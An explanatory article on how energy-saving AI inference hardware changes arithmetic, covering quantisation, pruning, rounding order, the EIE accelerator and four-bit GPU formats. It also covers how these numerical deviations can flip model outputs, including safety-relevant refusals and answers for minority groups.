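# Energy-efficient AI inference chips and the safety cost of departing from standard arithmetic

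## How inference chips save energy and what they change in the arithmetic

An inference chip is a processor, or part of one, that runs trained neural networks. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers it learns, and inference uses them to turn an input into an output, such as a label for a picture or the next word of a reply. Developers train a model once or a few times, but inference runs whenever somebody uses it, so the electricity bill grows with the number of users. Engineers therefore build special hardware for inference, called accelerators. Much of the energy that accelerators save comes from arithmetic that is less exact than, or at least different from, the arithmetic developers used to train and test the model.

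As a result, two slightly different networks can have the same name. Developers measure accuracy, refusals of dangerous requests and other behaviour with one kind of arithmetic, but the model may run with another when people use it. The difference is usually tiny, and how much it matters depends on how the chip saves energy, the model and the input.

### Where the energy goes

Most of the work in a neural network is a single operation that repeats from layer to layer: the chip multiplies a list of activations (the intermediate values it has computed from the input) by a matrix of weights. Han, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *EIE*, write a layer in which every input feeds every output as

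b = f(Wa + v)

Here a holds the incoming activations, W holds the weights, v is a fixed offset, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. To compute each entry of b, the chip adds up many products in a register called an accumulator. In the image networks of that period, a typical W had about 16 million weights and took up 64 megabytes.

The chip has to fetch all those weights from somewhere. Small, fast memory (SRAM) sits on the chip next to the arithmetic, and large, cheap memory (DRAM) sits outside it. Han and colleagues, who designed a chip to run compressed networks, printed these energy costs for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule):

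| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Reading 32 bits from a 32-kilobyte on-chip memory | 5 |
| Reading 32 bits from off-chip DRAM | 640 |

Fetching a weight from outside the chip takes 173 times as much energy as multiplying by it. A network with a billion connections, running 20 times a second, draws 12.8 watts for memory reads alone, which is far too much for a phone.

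Everything in that table now takes less energy, but fetching data from memory still takes far more than arithmetic. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses published measurements for Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. The chip's matrix units, which multiply small matrices in one instruction, use 0.52 pJ per operation. Its high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM beside the processor, uses 11.68 pJ per bit. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes about 187 pJ, while multiplying and adding takes about 1 pJ. The ratio is roughly 180 to 1, compared with 140 to 1 for the same comparison in the old table.

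*RPU* (2026) cites a lower figure for memory, 3.44 pJ per bit for a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what people count. For the older A100 chip, *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) splits a total of 13.1 pJ per bit into 4.6 for the memory and its link and 8.5 for moving the bit across the processor. Large on-chip memories also save less energy than the 45-nanometre table suggests, because their wires are long. In the model in *LLMET* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a 40-megabyte on-chip memory uses about 13 times less energy per bit than off-chip memory, not 128 times less.

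This imbalance affects language models most when they generate text. While the chip processes the prompt, it handles many tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, so each weight it fetches serves many multiplications. The model then generates its reply one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the full set of weights, as Lee and colleagues explain. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fills 140 gigabytes. At the H100's rates of energy use, one pass takes about 13 joules for fetching and 0.07 joules for multiplying.

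Operators reduce this energy use by serving many users in one batch, so that they share each fetch from memory. With enough sharing, computation can use more energy than memory, as Vartziotis and colleagues estimate it does for most of the models they examined. Their estimate probably overstates the energy used by computation, because it assumes six operations per weight per token, the usual count for training, while inference needs about two. Memory also limits speed. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

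### Number formats, quantisation and pruning

Chips can move less data by using shorter numbers. Most networks are trained in floating point, which works like scientific notation in base two. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. The 32-bit format (FP32) has 23 mantissa bits. Of the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 has 10 and bfloat16 (BF16) has 7. BF16 is less precise than FP16 so that it can keep the wide range of FP32.

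The spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers grows with their size. BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, and 2 apart between 256 and 512. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which rounds to exactly 1 in both BF16 and FP16. Fixed point keeps the spacing constant by storing each number as an integer multiple of a unit chosen in advance. Integer circuits are simpler and use less energy, but fixed point can't widen its spacing to represent numbers that outgrow its range.

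Quantisation replaces numbers by the nearest members of a small set that fewer bits can store. Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *OneComp*, set out the standard recipe for a weight w:

q = clamp(round(w / s) + z, q_min, q_max)

ŵ = s × (q − z)

The chip stores the integer q and computes with ŵ. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring levels, z is the integer that stands for zero, and "clamp" pushes anything out of range to the nearest end. The usual choice of scale divides the range of the weights by the range of the integers:

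s = (w_max − w_min) / (q_max − q_min)

With four bits, q runs from 0 to 15. If the weights lie between −0.6 and 0.9, s is 0.1 and z is 6. A weight of 0.234 is then stored as 8 and read back as 0.2. Within the range, the error never exceeds s/2, here 0.05. If a single stray weight raised the maximum to 6.9, s would grow to 0.5, and the error in every other weight could reach 0.25. Designers can clip the stray weight, which makes its own error large, or give each small group of weights, commonly 128, its own scale.

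Four-bit storage shrinks the 70-billion-weight model from 140 to about 35 gigabytes and cuts the 13 joules per pass to a little over 3. Narrow arithmetic also uses little energy. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) puts an 8-bit multiply-and-add at 0.1 pJ in a 7-nanometre process. Recent matrix units can multiply four-bit numbers directly.

Pruning sets some weights to zero so the chip doesn't have to store or multiply them. In the layers that Han and colleagues tested, between 4% and 25% of the weights remained. Each remaining weight needs a few extra bits to record its position.

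Skipping a multiplication by zero is exact, because the product would have been zero anyway. The network changes earlier, when someone sets its small weights to zero. Skipping activations that are exactly zero also leaves the sum unchanged, but skipping small nonzero activations changes it.

### The reference computation and departures from it

Chips can disagree even when they use the same weights in the same format, because rounding makes the order of addition matter. In BF16:

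(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In BF16, the sum of 256, 1 and 1 depends on the order of addition. Adding the first 1 to 256 gives 257, which BF16 can't represent. It lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last bit is zero, which is 256. The second 1 is lost in the same way. If the chip adds the two 1s first, the total is 258. In FP32 both orders give 258, which is one reason matrix units usually accumulate in more bits than they multiply. A wider accumulator makes the rounding errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues show that even in FP32, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 have two different sums, depending on the order.

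A trained model's output therefore depends on the arithmetic used to run it. The *reference computation* is the arithmetic in which developers trained, tested or verified the model, usually 16-bit or 32-bit floating point on known software. The *deviation* is the difference between the deployed chip's result and the reference result for the same model and input. The *deployed build* is the exact combination of weights, number format, software and chip that users use.

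Standard FP32 arithmetic also departs from exact mathematics. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which mathematically never falls as x rises. In FP32, raising x from 15 to 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

Energy-saving chips and their software depart from the reference in six main ways:

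| Departure | Source of the saving | Does the same input give the same result? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits | Less data to move, smaller multipliers | Yes, if nothing else changes |
| Skipped work | Fewer reads and multiplications | Yes |
| Another order or rounding | Parallel sums, simpler adders | Yes for a fixed program and batch; not always for a user of a shared service |
| Approximate algorithms | Fewer or cheaper operations | Usually yes |
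| Tolerated bit errors | Lower supply voltage | Partly: weak memory cells tend to fail again and again, other errors come and go |
| Analogue noise | Currents do the sums where the weights sit | No: some error stays fixed after writing, some differs at each reading |

Some approximate algorithms replace functions such as the exponential with substitutes that require less computation. Others are shortcuts that are mathematically exact but become inaccurate in practice. Manino and colleagues mention the Winograd and fast Fourier methods for convolution (the sliding-window sum in image networks), whose rounding errors build up differently from those of the plain method.

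The differences in the row on order and rounding come from deterministic arithmetic, although people often describe them as random. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each test sequence twice on its own and found that no token choices changed. When they ran the same sequences in batches of 32, some did. This happens because GPU software divides up long sums according to the size of the job, as *LLM-42* (2026) also describes. A request that shares the chip with 31 others therefore has its numbers added in a different order from a request that runs alone, and users can't control which requests share their batch.

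Changing the hardware has a similar effect. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two GPU generations need not add numbers in the same order, and that their matrix units also round differently. But in a cross-check on Apple's graphics software, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got bit-identical output regardless of the batch, so such variation is not inevitable.

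When a chip's deviation from standard arithmetic is repeatable, a developer can rerun the tests on the deployed build and needs only one run per input to see what that build does. If the deviation is random, a single pass proves little, so the developer has to repeat each test and report how often it fails.

### When a deviation changes the answer

The last layer of a classifier or language model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. The simplest way to choose is to take the highest. Call the gap between the highest logit and the second highest the margin, m, and suppose that the deviation moves no logit by more than e. In the worst case the leader drops by e and a rival gains e, so

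new gap ≥ m − 2e

The top answer can change only if m, the margin between the two highest logits, is at most 2e, where e is the largest possible error in each logit. With logits of 4.0 and 3.7 and an e of 0.1, the worst case is 3.9 against 3.8, so the top answer stays the same. With an e of 0.2, the logits could become 3.8 and 3.9, which would change the answer.

Under this rule, the top answer can change when the margin is small, but it doesn't have to. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) shows that the top answer stays the same exactly when no other answer gains on it by as much as the original gap between them. For example, a chip that added 5 to every logit would have a huge e but would not change the gaps or the top answer.

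Experiments fit the rule well. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared single and batched runs of a small language model over 32,640 token choices in FP16. Batching changed 62 of them, or 0.19%, and all 62 had a margin below 0.05. Only 4.3% of all the choices had a margin that small. When they repeated the comparison separately in three formats, batching changed 320 choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

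Quantisation causes larger deviations, but the comparisons it reverses still tend to have small margins. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines reward models, which score the replies of other models, under 30 combinations of model and quantisation method. Between 88.9% and 100% of the reversed comparisons had margins within two standard deviations of the quantisation noise. The pattern is weaker for language models that act as judges. For one four-bit judge, a calculation that assumed bell-shaped noise predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would change, but 37.6% did. The worst-case rule still holds there because it is plain algebra, but the assumption that large deviations are rare does not.

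This is also why a small average deviation offers limited comfort. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) derives a bound, with margins and deviations measured in probabilities instead of logits. For any threshold t above zero:

share of changed answers ≤ share of inputs with margin up to 2t + (average deviation) / t

Better hardware shrinks the second term. The first depends on how many close calls the model faces, which varies with the model and its users. If the average deviation is 0.001 and t is 0.02, the second term is 5%, and the first is the share of inputs with a margin of up to 0.04. Their sum is an upper bound, so the true share may be much lower, but we can't tell from an average which inputs it includes.

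Benchmark scores hide such changes because gains and losses cancel. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "flips" for answers that go from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, while accuracy stays about the same. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in half of those, more than 7% of the items had flipped.

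Generating text adds a further difficulty because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If 0.19% of choices change and the changes are independent, a 500-token reply has about a 61% chance of containing at least one changed token. After the first change, the model is continuing a different text. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on 100 school mathematics problems in both BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU, always choosing the top-ranked token. The outputs diverged on 59 problems. At the point of divergence, the median margin between the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases they were exactly tied. Where the outputs agreed, the median margin at matched steps was 5.9.

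Much of this divergence is harmless. When Du and colleagues had a larger model write short programs, only 26% were identical token for token, but 97.6% gave the same result when run. On the mathematics problems, however, the same model's final answer switched between right and wrong 19% of the time. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model on a hard mathematics test of only 30 problems, using twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across these combinations was about 9 percentage points in BF16, or just under three problems, and zero in FP32.

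A small margin can also trigger a more precise calculation while the model runs. Du and colleagues recomputed the last layer in FP32 only when the margin fell below 0.001, at about 1% of steps. On one type of GPU, this raised exact agreement between the formats by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit vanished at batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated. Another option is to train the model to produce larger margins. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this and reduced the number of changed tokens by 35%, but accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 2.9 points.

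### Reliability and safety

A chip is reliable if it does what its designers intended, but it can still be unsafe, meaning that people come to harm. If a model explains how to make a poison under the reference computation, hardware that reproduces every bit will give the same explanation. Deviations from the reference can also be harmless. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs of a model produced different next words, "know" and "have", which seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

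A developer who measures refusals in BF16 and then serves a four-bit version has tested a different build from the one people use. How far the test results apply to the served version depends on the margins in cases that could do harm, such as a request that the model only just refuses or a pedestrian that a camera system only just detects. Ordinary benchmarks may contain few such cases, and a numerical deviation in these cases can shift the system towards the harmful output or away from it.

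## EIE: a chip that runs a compressed network

Han and colleagues at Stanford University and Nvidia published the design for EIE (efficient inference engine), an AI accelerator, in 2016. It runs image networks that engineers have pruned by removing most of the weights, and it keeps the remaining weights in on-chip memory, where reads take far less energy than from off-chip memory. On average, the compressed networks are almost as accurate as the originals. Later studies of pruned networks found that the added errors fall mostly on rare and difficult inputs, so they barely affect average accuracy.

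EIE accelerates only fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output. These layers held most of the weights in the image networks of the time. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, had about 59 million of its 61 million weights in them.

### Shrinking the network

AlexNet takes up 240 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, far too much for on-chip memory. *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) had already shown how to shrink it. The method trains the network as usual, deletes every weight whose magnitude falls below a threshold, and then retrains the remaining weights to compensate for the deletions. This leaves 11% of AlexNet's weights. The two largest layers keep 9% each, and the small first layer keeps 84%.

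Next, a clustering algorithm sorts each layer's surviving weights into groups of similar values, and all the weights in a group share one value. EIE uses 16 groups, so the chip needs a table of 16 values and a four-bit index into that table for each weight. Further training adjusts the shared values, which don't have to be evenly spaced, unlike the levels in the quantisation recipe above.

If n weights of b bits each share k values, the compression ratio is

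r = nb / (n log₂ k + kb)

The term kb is the size of the table. With 16 weights of 32 bits and 4 shared values, r is 512 / (32 + 128), or 3.2. In a layer with a million surviving weights, the table adds almost nothing to the total size, so cutting each weight from 32 bits to 4 gives a ratio of about 8.

The last stage of Deep Compression, Huffman coding, gives common values shorter codes and loses no information. The compressed AlexNet takes up 6.9 megabytes, and its top answer is wrong on 42.78% of test images, the same as before compression. It uses five-bit indices in the fully connected layers. Four-bit indices, which EIE uses, raise the error to 42.79%, a net loss of about five images in 50,000. EIE doesn't use Huffman coding and stores every entry at the same length.

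### Storing and finding the remaining weights

A pruned matrix is mostly zeros, so the chip has to know where the surviving weights belong. EIE stores the matrix column by column as two lists: v holds the nonzero weights, and z holds the number of zeros before each of them. Each entry in z has four bits and can't count past 15, so a longer gap needs a filler zero in v. Han and colleagues give this example:

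v = [1, 2, 0, 3]

z = [2, 0, 15, 2]

To recover the column, read the lists in pairs:

- two zeros, then 1
- no zeros, then 2
- fifteen zeros, then the filler 0
- two zeros, then 3

The original column is therefore 0, 0, 1, 2, followed by eighteen zeros and a 3. Its 23 entries would take 736 bits as 32-bit numbers, while the four pairs take 32 bits. On the chip, v holds indices into the table of shared weights, not the weights themselves. A separate list of pointers records where each column starts.

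The main design has 64 processing elements, small units that each have their own memory and one multiplier. Each unit stores every 64th row of the matrix and counts zeros only within its own rows. To compute a layer, the chip repeats these steps:

1. A detection circuit finds the next activation that isn't zero. In typical networks about 70% are zero, because each layer ends by replacing negative numbers with zero (a function called ReLU).
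2. The chip sends that activation and its column number to all 64 units.
3. Each unit looks up where its part of the column starts and ends, and reads the entries.
4. The table turns each four-bit index into a 16-bit fixed-point weight.
5. The unit multiplies the weight by the activation and adds the product to the accumulator for that row. A running total of the zero counts gives the row number.

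Suppose a single unit held the example column, and the activation was 0.5. It would add 0.5 to row 3, 1 to row 4 and 1.5 to row 23. The filler zero would cost it one useless multiplication at row 20. The whole calculation for output i is

b_i = ReLU( Σ S[I_ij] × a_j )

where the sum covers only those columns j in which both the weight and the activation are nonzero. I_ij is the four-bit index and S is the table.

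### The claimed savings

Han and colleagues attribute the energy savings to four factors: 120× from reading on-chip memory instead of DRAM, 10× from pruning, 8× from weight sharing and 3× from skipping zero activations. Their product is 28,800×. The 8× for weight sharing leaves out the zero counts, which take up as much space as the indices. Including them brings each surviving weight to eight bits and reduces the factor to 4×.

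The team compared EIE with three processors that ran the uncompressed networks. These are averages over nine layers from three networks:

| Processor | EIE is faster by | EIE uses less energy by |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7-5930K (desktop CPU) | 189× | 24,000× |
| Nvidia Titan X (desktop GPU) | 13× | 3,400× |
| Nvidia Tegra K1 (mobile GPU) | 307× | 2,700× |

The power figures for the three processors come from measurements, and those for EIE come from simulations of a chip layout. All the comparisons use one input at a time. Han and colleagues chose this because a car that has to detect pedestrians can't wait for a batch of images, but it is also the setting in which a GPU is least efficient.

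The times and power readings in the two papers show how much this matters. For one AlexNet layer with 4,096 input values and 4,096 output values, the Titan X uses about 39 millijoules per input and EIE about 0.007, a ratio of roughly 5,400. When the GPU processes 64 inputs together, it uses only about 1.5 millijoules per input, and the ratio drops to about 210. The GPU is then faster than EIE, taking 8.9 microseconds per input compared with 12.2.

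DaDianNao, a 2014 accelerator that also kept its weights on the chip but didn't compress them, is probably a fairer comparison. Han and colleagues estimated that a larger EIE, made in the same 28-nanometre process as DaDianNao, would do 19 times as much work per joule.

### Exact and inexact steps

Skipping zeros introduces no error, and the zero counts reproduce the pruned matrix exactly. Only pruning, weight sharing and fixed-point arithmetic change the network's output. Pruning and weight sharing happen before the weights are loaded onto the chip, so a developer can test their effects on any computer.

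Pruning can cause larger deviations than rounding does. Retraining moves the surviving weights, which in effect creates a new network. Its logits are not guaranteed to stay close to the old ones, so even an answer with a wide margin can change.

Han and colleagues tested the effect of fixed-point arithmetic on AlexNet's accuracy:

| Arithmetic | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 80.3% |
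| 16-bit fixed point | 79.8% |
| 8-bit fixed point | 53% |

The 80.3% matches AlexNet's top-5 accuracy in *Deep Compression*. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. AlexNet's first guess was correct 57.2% of the time. The 16-bit arithmetic lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, a net loss of 250 correct answers on 50,000 test images. The number of images that switch between right and wrong in either direction may be much larger.

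EIE saved little energy in return for this loss. A 16-bit fixed-point multiplication takes about a sixth as much energy as a 32-bit floating-point one, but arithmetic accounts for only 13% of each unit's power. Han and colleagues note that a 32-bit version of EIE would have needed hardly more power or area. Accuracy probably collapsed at 8 bits more because the number range was chosen crudely than because of a general limit, since later 8-bit methods lose less than one percentage point on a different ImageNet network.

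### Which images a compressed network gets wrong

Flips may also be concentrated in particular kinds of image. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks from scratch for each setting, so that they could separate the effects of compression from the ordinary variation between training runs. For ImageNet they used ResNet-50, a network with far fewer fully connected weights than AlexNet. They then applied two tests:

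- For each of the 1,000 classes, they checked whether accuracy had shifted by significantly more or less than overall accuracy.
- For each image, they compared the most common label among the compressed networks with the most common label among the uncompressed ones.

The uncompressed networks averaged 76.68% accuracy.

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant shift | Images with a new most common label |
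|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The smallest numbers in this table are probably mostly noise. At the significance level the team used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would show a shift by chance alone. 16-bit storage, which hardly alters a network, produced 58 such classes and 2,019 images counted as changed. The effect of pruning is clear at 70% and above. At 90%, accuracy is down by four points, but the usual label has changed on 10% of the images. Some affected classes gained accuracy, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

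Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven damage than pruning. That is true when the compressed networks take up equal storage. 8-bit weights take a quarter of the space of 32-bit ones, and pruning has to remove at least 75% of the weights to match that. The conclusion isn't clear at equal accuracy, because the 30% pruned networks and the 8-bit fixed-point ones both scored 76.46%, and the pruned ones had fewer shifted classes.

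Many of the changed images were hard, and even the uncompressed network got only 39.81% of them right. The team asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, half of them changed. The participants found a wrong or inadequate official label on 20% of the changed images and 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of the changed images required a fine distinction, such as rock crab or fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the new answers may therefore be no worse than the old ones. The networks' response to damaged images is more worrying for safety. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by a further 40% relative to the unpruned network on images with one kind of camera noise, but by only 8% on images with altered brightness.

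*Deep Compression* removed 89% of AlexNet's weights, close to the table's 90% row, without lowering its average accuracy. AlexNet had more redundant weights than ResNet-50, so the table may overstate the damage to the networks that EIE ran. Neither *Deep Compression* nor the EIE paper reports accuracy by class.

A follow-up looked at bias. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to decide whether celebrities in photographs were blond. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, while blond people not labelled male made up 14%. Pruning 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the errors changed unevenly:

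| Error | Group | Before pruning | Relative increase | After pruning (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a non-blond person blond | Male | 0.93% | 49.54% | 1.4% |
| Calls a non-blond person blond | Not male | 4.12% | 6.32% | 4.4% |
| Misses a blond person | Male | 62.65% | 8.41% | 68% |
| Misses a blond person | Not male | 19.09% | 40.30% | 27% |

The 49.54% increase that the paper emphasises is relative to a small starting number. The rate of missed blond people rose more among those not labelled male, in both relative and absolute terms. Pruning hurt both groups, and which group it hurt more depends on the type of error.

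### Rare diseases, speakers and network attacks

In medicine, rare cases often matter most. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) pruned networks that detect diseases in chest X-rays, again with 30 training runs. Average performance held up until they had removed about 60% of the weights, but performance on rare diseases generally fell earlier and further than on common ones. In the 5% of images on which the original and heavily pruned networks disagreed most, the five rarest classes were 3 to 15 times more common than in the other images.

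Holste and colleagues used only one pruning method and didn't retrain the networks afterwards, whereas *Deep Compression* does. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, therefore tried four methods on chest X-rays and skin photographs. Performance on rarer classes generally fell earlier and further under all four, including the two that trained the network after pruning. The best method was one of these two, so its advantage may come from the training rather than from how it chooses which weights to remove. Khalid and colleagues suspect that a network learns common diseases in many overlapping ways and rare ones in only a few, so pruning is more likely to remove something essential for a rare disease.

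Some of this damage is avoidable. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, pruned a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks. Removing 80% of the weights from every layer halved the average score per class (F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms) from 0.542 to 0.271. Most of the loss came from the first layer, which has only 192 weights. Pruning left 38 of them and cut off almost half of the layer's filters from the input. When Biswas left the first layer intact and pruned the rest as before, the score fell by only 0.013. The large networks in the medical studies don't have such a small first layer, so this explanation may not apply to them. But the result suggests that developers should check how a pruning method treats each layer before accepting the damage as unavoidable. *Deep Compression* kept 84% of the weights in AlexNet's first layer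 and so avoided this mistake.

Results for speech recognition are mixed. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that pruning half the weights of a large speech recogniser more than doubled the measured disparity between Black and Asian speakers on one test set. In the smallest models, pruning narrowed the gap between groups, but only because it raised the error rate most for the best-served group. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites an earlier speech study in which one form of pruning reduced bias. Developers therefore need the error rate for each group, because the gap can shrink while recognition gets worse for everyone.

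### What lasted of the design

Seven years after EIE, its designers reviewed the chip in *Retrospective* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and counted pairing four-bit weights with 16-bit activations among its successes. Software for language models later adopted the same pairing, since fetching weights is the bottleneck there too. *Retrospective* also lists commercial chips from Nvidia, Samsung and the camera-chip maker Ambarella that exploit zeros.

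They also acknowledge several weaknesses. Half of the weight storage goes to the zero counts. Each processing element has one multiplier surrounded by circuits that only find the next weight, a design that is hard to adapt to processors that do many multiplications in lockstep. EIE also can't accelerate convolutional layers, and its on-chip memory is too small for language models. A model with 70 billion weights, pruned to 10% of its weights, would need about 53,000 of EIE's processing elements.

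GPUs still handle irregular sparsity, in which the zeros can be anywhere, poorly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) explains that it usually prevents use of the fast matrix units on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Using the slower general-purpose cores instead saves time only when less than about 1% of the weights are nonzero.

Nvidia instead uses a regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity, which its data-centre chips have supported since the Ampere generation of 2020. In every group of four neighbouring weights, at most two may be nonzero. The chip stores these two with a two-bit position for each, picks out the matching activations and does half the multiplications. Every group has the same amount of work, so no unit has to wait for another. But developers must remove half the weights, even in layers that need more of them. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports that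 2:4 pruning reduced a language model's accuracy on reasoning tasks to 15.3%, while removing only two weights in eight left it at 51.6%, close to the original. Nvidia's hardware doesn't accelerate the milder pattern directly, so *SlideSparse* rearranges the weights into 2:4 blocks.

In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) asks whether a developer should prune to 2:4 or use shorter numbers. Given the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.5, pruning keeps the two largest in magnitude, 0.9 and −0.5. The squares of all four weights add up to 1.23, and the squares of the two removed weights add up to 0.17, so pruning loses 14% of the total, however precisely the chip stores the other two. For random weights with a bell-shaped distribution, the average loss is 13.2%, or a relative error of about 36%. A 2:4 matrix with 8-bit values needs five bits per original weight, including the positions. Plain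 five-bit integers take the same space and have an error of 5.5%.

Ordinary 8-bit floating point was also faster than 2:4 pruning with 16-bit values on all three GPUs that Qin tested. Pruning helps only when the chip has no shorter format left to use. On an H100, adding 2:4 pruning to 8-bit arithmetic made a language model process prompts 27% faster. When Qin ran the same pruned weights without the sparse hardware, the speed gain disappeared and the score on school mathematics problems stayed the same.

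The speed gain required long retraining. The 8-bit model solved 55% of the mathematics problems before pruning and 3% immediately afterwards. A version that other developers had retrained on 13 billion tokens solved 63%. Qin's version, retrained on one billion tokens of different text, solved 31%. Yet the two versions were almost equally good at predicting text, which is the usual measure of recovery. On Blackwell chips, four-bit sparsity uses a different pattern that removes weights in neighbouring pairs. Qin's retrained model solved 13% with that pattern, compared with 46% without pruning.

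Nvidia still builds sparse matrix units into its chips, but software support is shrinking. Qin reports that vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source tools for running and compressing language models, dropped 2:4 sparsity in 2026 because few people used it.

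## Nvidia and AMD matrix units: four-bit numbers and undocumented rounding

GPUs gain more from shorter numbers than from pruning. The newest ones from Nvidia and AMD can multiply four-bit numbers in their matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. Software rounds the numbers to four bits before they enter the unit. The unit then rounds the sums in ways that the makers seldom document and that change between chip generations.

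### Four-bit numbers with a shared scale

A four-bit floating-point number (FP4) has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. That leaves only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Real weights and activations don't fit this range, so the software divides them into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. Fasoli, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Is Finer Better?*, set out the general method, which for FP4 amounts to

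s = R_scale(x_max / 6)

q_i = R_FP4(x_i / s)

x̂_i = s × q_i

Here x_max is the largest magnitude in the block, and 6 is the largest FP4 value. R_scale rounds to a number the scale format can represent, and R_FP4 rounds to the nearest FP4 value.

The two main four-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, differ in their blocks and scales. MXFP4 is an open industry standard, and NVFP4 is Nvidia's own format for its Blackwell chips.

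| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Values that share a scale | 32 | 16 |
| Scale (8 bits in both) | Power of two | Floating point with 3 mantissa bits |
| Storage per value, including the scale | 4.25 bits | 4.5 bits |
| Scale if the largest value is 10 | 2 | 1.625 |
| Value the chip uses in place of 10 | 8 | 9.75 |

The ideal scale for this block would be 10/6, or about 1.67, which would turn the 10 into a 6. MXFP4 scales must be powers of two, so the scale is rounded to 2. The 10 then becomes 5, halfway between 4 and 6, and is rounded to 4 because ties go to the value whose mantissa bit is zero. Multiplying by the scale again gives 8. NVFP4 can round the scale to 1.625, so the 10 becomes 6.15, which rounds to 6 and comes back as 9.75. This example ignores NVFP4's additional 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. MXFP4's coarser scale allows simpler circuits, since multiplying by a power of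 two only changes the exponent.

One large value can make the other values in its block round to zero. Suppose the block also contains 3, −2 and 1. With a largest value of 10, MXFP4 happens to store all three exactly, while NVFP4 stores them as 3.25, −1.625 and about 0.81. If the largest value is 100 instead, the scale rises to at least 16 in both formats. The smallest nonzero number is then at least 8, so 3, −2 and 1 all become zero. Such outliers are common in language models, where some activations are up to about 100 times larger than the average. An outlier can distort 15 other values in NVFP4 and 31 in MXFP4.

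With an ideal scale, every value smaller than a 24th of the block's largest becomes zero. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, call this range the dead zone. They prove that for typical distributions of weights, almost every value would eventually become zero as blocks got larger, because the largest value would also grow and more of the others would fall in the dead zone.

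A common remedy is to add and subtract the values in a block in a fixed pattern (a Hadamard rotation) before rounding. This spreads an outlier over the whole block, and an opposite rotation of the other matrix cancels the first in the product. Egiazarian and colleagues found that rotation improves MXFP4 but makes plain rounding to NVFP4 worse. NVFP4 already stores the largest value in each block almost as precisely as an 8-bit number, and rotation removes that advantage.

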